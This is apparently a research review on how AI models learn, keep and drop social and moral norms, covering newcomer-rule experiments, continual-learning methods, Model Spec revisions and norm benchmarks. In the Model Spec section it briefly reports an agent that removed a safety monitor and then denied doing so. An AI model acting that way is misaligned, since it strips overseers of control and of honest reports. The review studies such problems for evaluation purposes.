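The model running the component made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model, followed the rule in 69% of messages on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5-nano. Infer + Edit depended most on the choice of model, probably because a wrong description of the rule spoils every message that follows.

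Some rules were also much easier than others. The components included a tick symbol 79% of the time, but used "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time. Social understanding seems unlikely to explain that difference. A model might work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and then lose count. The study's control experiment let the newcomer read everyone's reasoning without following any rule, but did not tell it the rule. The scores therefore combine failures to discover a rule with failures to follow it.

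The comparison with memory alone also seems somewhat unfair. With memory alone, the newcomer is told to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage, but is never told about a rule. With Infer + Edit and Contrastive, it is told that the members share a hidden rule and are unhelpful to anyone who breaks it. Some of the improvement may come from knowing that a rule exists. Wynn and colleagues could reply that a competent newcomer should expect a group to have rules, as people do. But a care home could tell an agent to expect rules in one sentence, so it would be useful to know how much that sentence alone would help.

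### Copying what doesn't matter

In a further experiment, members also had personal habits, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Nobody excluded the newcomer for leaving these out. The components copied them anyway, and those that followed the real rule more often also tended to copy more habits. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which track when members refuse to answer, copied the habits somewhat less.

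In one run, the rule was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind component inferred that every message needed the lightning symbol, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also assigned the two symbols different uses, with lightning marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists.

Many of the models copied habits more often than they followed the rule, but this comparison can mislead because a message counts as copying if it contains any of the habits. If a model copied each of three habits 40% of the time, independently, 78% of its messages would contain at least one. Copying also had no downside, so a newcomer that didn't know which features mattered could reasonably include them all.

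Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying take up words the newcomer needed for its answer. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which takes about 110 words, or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Nearly every combination did worse, although the newcomer and its component were both told about the limit. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the component models, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its rule-following, whichever component it was running.

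The researchers conclude that the models kept copying. The limit and the new habits were introduced together, so the limit could explain some of the drop, but the combinations that had copied most in the earlier experiment also tended to have the largest drops in this one. According to research that Wynn and colleagues cite, young children do better. They also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside for them.

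A care-home robot with this problem would learn to knock by watching the nurses. It might also learn to straighten every blanket because one nurse always does, and so deliver the medicine late. The learner in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard made a similar mistake, though it learned by a very different method.

Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should work out whether a message would still have been rejected without a given feature. In the debate, a newcomer could test this by leaving out one feature at a time. Four suspected rules would take about four attempts, and a failed attempt would use up only one round of replies. In a care home, the same test would require a robot to walk in on a resident to see whether anyone objects, so the robot should ask a nurse instead.

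### What can arbitrary rules show about moral norms?

Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that the models could not already know them from their training text. They also argue that real communities enforce many arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and greetings. Both points are reasonable. An agent that can't tell an enforced rule from one person's habit will probably make the same mistake about more important rules.

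Moral norms differ from the experiment's rule about the word "drendal" in ways that could make them easier or harder to learn. A language model already knows that people generally knock before entering a bedroom, so it would have far fewer possibilities to consider. But in a home that forbids knocking, the same knowledge would mislead it. Moral norms also have reasons behind them, while the "drendal" rule has none, and a simple program can check whether a message contains the word. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether models can detect what a group enforces, but weak evidence about whether they can judge right and wrong.

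The rule also stays the same throughout a run, so the study doesn't measure forgetting or order spread. Its set-up does suggest that a newcomer would find it hard to detect a repeal. If the members reversed the lightning rule and began to reject messages containing the symbol, the newcomer would soon find out. But if they merely dropped the rule, they would still answer messages containing the symbol, and the newcomer could learn of the repeal only by noticing that they had stopped using it themselves. Likewise, nobody will complain if the robot keeps knocking after the knocking rule has lapsed. Unneeded knocking is harmless, but it would be harmful to keep following a lapsed rule that makes residents wait for a member of staff.

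A larger newcomer would probably follow more rules. In the component tests, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model scored nearly twice as high as the other two, and none of the three is close to the strongest models of late 2026. It's less clear that a larger model would stop copying. Claude Sonnet did badly with memory alone, and Gemma, the strongest of the three component models, was the one whose rule-following fell by more than half when copying put it at a disadvantage. Even Gemma kept to exact-count rules only 28% of the time. A fair test would give a current leading model the same memory, tell it that the group has a rule, and see whether it still copies the sonnets.

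### When a prompt is enough

An agent that is told a norm doesn't have to discover it, but a prompt may still be the wrong place for what the agent needs to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways of updating a model as the world changes, and divides change into two kinds. Change in "space" brings a new subject, as when a robot moves from a care home to a hospital. In change in "time", the task stays the same while the world around it changes, as when the care home replaces its rule about knocking.

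The study tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two change only the prompt. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best, and ACE edits a playbook of advice. Four change the weights. Plain fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest, and SDFT also pulls the model towards its previous version as it learns. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, and SDPO trains on pairs of answers that the previous version generated. The remaining two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress new material into a small added part or a temporary adjustment.

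The prompt methods learned new subjects quickly but also forgot them quickly. The model studied tool use, finance and biology in turn. GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. GEPA lost its gain because it kept rewriting a single prompt as the model moved from subject to subject. A developer who saved a separate prompt for each subject would lose nothing, as long as the model used the right one.

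Changed facts are closer to changed norms. The researchers took copies of Wikipedia from four successive months and tested the model on facts that had changed and, to measure locality, on facts that had not. GEPA had the highest F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) on changed facts, with 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third. Meanwhile, its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, because the search for a better prompt did not include them. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained less on changed facts, 1.6 points on average, but without the same trade-off. The paper calls clinging to outdated beliefs "catastrophic memorizing", a term that would also fit a robot that kept knocking after the norm had changed.

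A third test asked the model to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. The reports covered 2015 to 2020, and each one contains only a faint signal. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT reached about 62%. (By the end of the sequence there were few later years left to test, so that figure is shaky.)

The last test used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%, though it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

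The study concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. Its results fit the rule of thumb that a prompt is enough when the change can be described in a few sentences and the model can already do what is described, but the weights have to change when the model must learn a new skill or a weak pattern spread over many examples. A prompt is enough to drop the knocking rule, but it may not be enough to teach the model to tell from a resident's voice whether she wants company.

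This evidence is indirect because the study contains no norms. Most of its tests also use one small model, and it presents the stages in only one order. It leaves out the most obvious way to manage a hundred house rules, which is to store them separately and look up the relevant ones for each task. GEPA's poor locality suggests that letting a program rewrite the rules to raise a score is risky, but it is much weaker evidence against letting a manager change one line.

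### OpenAI rewrites its rules

Large AI companies also state norms for their models in writing. OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

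Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance in the revised spec on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want, and a new default of following relevant social norms. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules about style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the strictest prohibitions unchanged. One principle, about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, kept its content but moved from the level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can explicitly override.

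Mowshowitz also objects to what OpenAI counts as style. The old text had whole sections of instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he considers values. Whoever sorts the rules before an update can evidently change a value by classifying it as style.

The Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A care home could therefore put its rule about knocking in its own instructions and change it at any time. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends this arrangement by arguing that if a model were trained to obey only instructions it considered good for society, the company would have to decide what is moral across a very wide range of questions.

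OpenAI's own rules take longer to change, because the company has to train its models to follow them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods for the five values and accepts that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, and describes the company as continually refining its systems to follow it more closely. As an example of the remaining gap, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

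Even a published norm may depend on the model's weights. When OpenAI deletes a style rule, a model trained under the old rule will probably keep the style until further training removes it. The model's behaviour may change months after the date on the revised document, or change only in part.

The new default about social norms also brings back the problem of inferring norms, since communities leave most of them unstated. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says the model should point out what people may have overlooked and let them decide. If the robot notices that nurses have stopped knocking, it should tell the manager and keep following the rule until she answers. This approach seems right, and it would also limit the damage when a model mistakes a habit for a norm.

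### When training weakens the prompt

Keeping norms in a prompt works only if the model can still act on instructions that go against its training. Dierking and colleagues found that models can lose this ability when trained to take one side on cultural questions. They tested each model by giving it an explicit principle, such as putting individual autonomy first even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when told to.

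The original models were highly steerable. By the end of training, Llama-3.1 scored close to zero on steerability. It still followed instructions that agreed with its training, but it chose the trained answer even when told to take the other side. This loss of steerability extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. It was greater with longer training and with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss appeared later when the models answered in their own words. Some versions could still argue for a view that they no longer chose when given two options.

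Most of the loss came with a failure to recognise which answer an instruction called for, so the researchers trained the final Llama models on recognition alone. Recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The recognition and steering questions had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be simple transfer from one to the other.

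The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, and they do not claim it represents commercial models, which train on many objectives at once. They also propose a training method that keeps a chosen mix of views in a model's default answers, but they have not yet studied whether a model trained this way can still be steered.

For the care home, the risk is greatest when its own rule differs from what the supplier taught the robot. Suppose the supplier trained the robot heavily on politeness, including knocking. If the manager posted a notice telling it to knock, it would do so whether or not it was reading the notice. But a notice telling it to use the soft light instead could fail, and the manager might rewrite it several times before suspecting the model. The supplier could reduce this risk by adding training examples that pair a house rule with a question about which action fits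 it, with some rules that require knocking and others that forbid it.

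## How should continual norm learning be tested?

A supplier that retrains a robot to follow unfamiliar house rules needs to know whether the training worked and what else it changed. Each kind of test used so far measures part of this. The table compares the tests on uptake (the agent learns a new norm), retention (it keeps earlier norms that are still in force), reversal (it drops an answer once the community has reversed or repealed the norm behind it), locality, and order spread.

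| Kind of test | Uptake | Retention | Reversal | Locality | Order spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy test | No | Only if repeated after each update | No, the answer key keeps the old verdict | Only if repeated after each update | No |
| Edit test | Yes | Only if edits follow one another | Yes, one verdict at a time | Yes | No |
| Staged test in two orders | Yes | Yes | Only if a later stage withdraws an earlier lesson | Only if it includes unrelated questions | Yes |
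| Historical series | Yes | Partly, because many old answers expire | Yes, where the records date the change | Hardly, because many norms change together | No, history has one order |
| Live community | Yes | Only if further norms follow | Only if the community changes a norm | Only if it has several norms | Hardly, because events depend on what the agent does |

### What the tests have found

Fixed tests can be demanding. For example, MoralExceptQA places three common norms, including queueing, in many unusual contexts, according to *ABHBench* (2026). But it tests only whether a model recognises exceptions to norms it already has.

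An edit test like CounterMoral changes a verdict and checks the result. A simpler version changes a rule in the prompt. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated household robot during a Korean New Year celebration. In 11 episodes, it reversed the family's stated rules, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven leading models passed 57 of the 77 model-episode combinations under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 under the reversed ones. Today's best models can evidently follow a stated rule that goes against custom. But each model read only one version of the rule at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robot that has spent months under the old rule would switch.

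Only staged tests are designed to measure how much results vary with the order of training. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught a language model ten biomedical tasks in eight different orders, retesting it on all the earlier tasks after each stage. With plain sequential training, average final accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 36.2% depending on the order. With an adapter method that separates the tasks, it stayed between 72.0% and 73.3%, close to the roughly 76% reached by a model that learned all ten tasks together. Neither this benchmark nor the staged DPO experiments described earlier required the model to drop something it had been taught, so a method that could never drop a norm might do very well on either.

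ProgressGym's historical series covers nine centuries, but it can't show when a particular norm changed. Statutes are much better dated. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) has 1,670 questions based on Thai court decisions and stores each law in two versions, the one in force on the day of the decision and the current one. In one case, a woman claims her dead sister's social security payment. She gets nothing under the 1999 text that applied, but a 2015 amendment made siblings eligible, so a model that uses the current law will wrongly answer that she can have the money.

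Across 13 models, reading the current version of an amended law lowered scores by 0.25 points out of 10. When the law no longer existed in the current text, the drop was 0.79. Amendments that only changed the wording did not lower scores, while those that changed the rule lowered them by 0.45. A separate score for citing the right sections did not reveal the problem, because a section usually keeps its number when its content changes.

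Live communities can test whether an agent discovers a norm that nobody states, which is harder. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of practice, the agent has to run an errand without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in working out what the norm was.

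The norms in NormGym stay fixed, but one episode suggests that models could be slow to detect the repeal of a prohibition. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly came to believe that agents must not move near members of another group. It kept this belief after watching other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only when one of its own moves was penalized. A repeal would produce the same kind of evidence, because agents would do what was once prohibited without being penalized.

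### Why one test after training is not enough

An unchanged robot can pass its test in May and fail in July because the household has changed a rule. The test's answer key also goes out of date when rules change. About half of the 156,650 Thai court decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since changed. In their earlier benchmark, built on the statutes of 2024, 2.3% of the citations were out of date two years later. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of the law.

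The robot can also change while the rules stay the same, for example when a supplier updates it to fix its navigation or improve its manners. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no number of answers collected from a model before an update can guarantee how it will answer afterwards. The home therefore needs to retest the robot after every update, including those that aren't supposed to affect norms.

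Even a well-timed test can miss whether an agent acts on a new norm. *LeKUBE* (2024), a benchmark for updating legal models, includes a task in which the model recites the new text of a statute. This is a fair test of memory, but a robot could perfectly recite the June notice forbidding knocking and still knock. *STALE* (2026) tested assistants with long-term memory on 400 scenarios in which a later event makes an earlier memory obsolete. Models that recognised an outdated memory did not necessarily act on the new information, and questions that assumed the old information was still true easily misled them. After the June notice, a tester should therefore ask both "Is knocking allowed?" and "How many times should I knock before going in?", and watch what the robot does at a door.

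### The Moral Consistency Pipeline

One response is to test continuously. In *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues (2025) propose a program that writes its own ethical scenarios, puts them to a language model, scores the replies and uses the scores to choose the next scenarios. The program needs no human verdicts. It gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 that combines measures of neutral language, lack of toxicity and coherent reasoning.

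The researchers ran it on GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek with 500 scenarios about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment. The reported replies add up to 493 for one model and 510 for the other, which the paper does not explain. The models' average scores, 0.79 and 0.81, did not differ significantly. Fewer than 5% of replies counted as unsafe, though more than half were borderline. Ethical scores correlated negatively with toxicity (−0.81) and had almost no correlation with response time.

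These findings are weaker than they look. The ethical score is calculated partly from toxicity, so some of the correlation follows from the formula. Coherence is the similarity in meaning between the scenario and the reply, so "always knock" and "never knock" would probably score about the same. The paper concludes that moral reasoning is stable over time, but it bases this on response times, which cover only seconds, and neither model received an update during the study.

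A more basic limit is that the pipeline measures consistency without any outside standard of right and wrong. It calculates stability as 1 minus the average change in score from one cycle to the next, so a robot's stability falls even if its scores shift because it has correctly adopted a new rule. A robot that ignores the manager and behaves as before can still get a perfect stability score.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a model can become more consistent in its moral judgments without becoming better at moral reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. After training, swapping the order of the options on difficult dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking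 the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem slightly more often.

Continuous testing is still useful as an alarm. If a robot's answers shift suddenly, someone can check whether a decision by the home explains the change. The home would need a second alarm for when it has made a decision but the robot's answers haven't changed.

### Is there a benchmark for changing moral norms?

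A suitable benchmark would teach an agent a sequence of moral norms, including additions, exceptions and repeals, in several orders. Five arXiv searches for work since 2025 found no such benchmark, but they did not cover the general web, so one may exist elsewhere.

The nearest match is about privacy. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) tested their program SocialBot on 1,536 short artificial dialogues. In each one, a user states two preferences and then two norms about sharing them, and a second user asks a question. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is supposed to be "I can't say."

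SocialBot gave the expected answer every time, which confirms that the program does what its logic prescribes. But the researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, and another reader might think Plato was only making an exception for juice. Two norms are also too few to measure forgetting. Because the program only checks whether it may share something, it treats "required" and "optional" alike and cannot represent the repeal of a duty like knocking.

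Other benchmarks have useful parts. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) has separate legal questions for repeals, corrections, extensions and implicit repeals, where a later act replaces an earlier one without mentioning it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests the memory of programming agents and scores several abilities separately. Four of these have obvious counterparts in a care home: keeping an exact rule, replacing an outdated one, carrying a change through to places the update didn't mention, and applying feedback only within its stated scope.

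### A protocol assembled from published parts

The following protocol combines parts from the studies above and a few others. It is not an existing benchmark, and nobody has shown that the parts work together.

1. Write a set of dated lessons. Each gives the day it takes effect, who decided it, and which earlier norm it changes, if any. Include additions, exceptions, reversals and repeals.
2. Question the agent before it has any lessons, to find out which of them contradict what it already believes.
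3. Teach copies of the agent the same lessons in several orders. Let each lesson come first at least once, and let some copies hear of a repeal before they hear of the rule.
4. Repeat every order a few times with different random seeds.
5. After each stage, ask about all the lessons so far and about unrelated norms. Put a date in every question, so that the agent has to say what the home requires now and what it required in May.
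6. Score the answers that should persist separately from those that should change.
7. Teach another copy everything at once, by full retraining, and compare.

Because the lessons carry dates, any order spread beyond the usual variation between repeats is a fault.

Repeating each order matters because chance variation can look like an order effect. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, four training methods ranked in exactly opposite ways under two orders that differed only in their last two tasks. The researchers traced the reversal to chance variation on the first task, which the two orders shared. They ran each order three times. At that rate, testing all 24 orders of four lessons would take 72 runs for each method. Ten lessons have more than 3.6 million orders, so a tester has to pick a few, as Zeng and colleagues did.

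The same study gives a reason to report final accuracy alongside forgetting. Its version of backward transfer compares later results with starting scores, and with four tasks, the first task gets 11/18 of the weight in those starting scores. A model that learns its first task badly has little accuracy to lose and plenty of room to improve, so it can appear to remember well.

*norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) is a good model for the sixth step. It tests models on figures in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and age limits, as of a stated date. It also stores the history of each figure, so an answer can be graded as correct, outdated, wrong or impossible to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, while 6.5% of its answers were outdated and 46.4% were wrong. Separating outdated answers from wrong ones is useful because a robot that gives last year's rule needs the update,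 while one that invents rules needs a different remedy.

Nicolaysen's results also suggest that tests can overcount outdated answers, because a wrong guess is more likely to match an old value when a figure has had many of them. Outdated answers appeared to be 17.8 points more common for figures that changed after a model's training data ended. When he counted only the most recent different figure as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points and could have been due to chance. The problem is worse for norms because they have only three possible statuses. If knocking has been required, then forbidden, and is now optional, every wrong answer is an outdated one. Testers should therefore compare norms that have changed equally often.

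In most tests that train a model in stages, a second model trained on all the data at once shows the best result that can be expected. This no longer holds when some of the norms have lapsed. The comparison is then fair only if the second model is also given the norms' dates, or is trained only on the norms still in force.

A test's expected answers also have to be updated when the norms being taught change. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark built from written policies, uses fixed templates to generate its questions from individual rules. When a rule changes, only the questions that depend on it can be regenerated, without changing the rest.

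### A good average and a lapsed rule

Suppose the care home required knocking in March, told the robot in April to enter at once during an alarm, and repealed the knocking rule in June, making knocking optional. A tester asks three copies of the robot 200 questions about the rules in force in July. Two copies learned the lessons in stages, in different orders, and the third was fully retrained. The figures are invented.

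| Questions | Number | Staged, repeal heard last | Staged, repeal heard first | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other house rules | 140 | 138 | 137 | 129 |
| Entering during an alarm | 50 | 49 | 49 | 46 |
| Knocking on an ordinary visit | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All correct answers | 200 | 188 (94%) | 186 (93%) | 184 (92%) |

Both staged copies still apply a rule that the home has dropped, yet their average scores are higher than full retraining's. The failure barely lowers their averages because only one question in 20 concerns the repeal. That proportion is realistic, since most rules don't change in a given month. The averages also differ little between the two lesson orders, but only because both orders failed to teach the repeal.

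Scoring the two kinds of norm separately shows the problem. On the norms that should persist, the staged copies score 98% and the retrained one 92%. On the norm that changed, the staged copies score 10% and 0%, and the retrained one 90%. Ten questions on the changed norm are too few for a precise figure, and a real test should have more, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The wrong answers also help identify the cause. If the staged copies answered "required" in all 19 of their mistakes about knocking, the robots are still following the March rule rather than confused about doors. The supplier should then look for whatever is preserving that rule, such as old examples in a replay store or a penalty on changing the weights.
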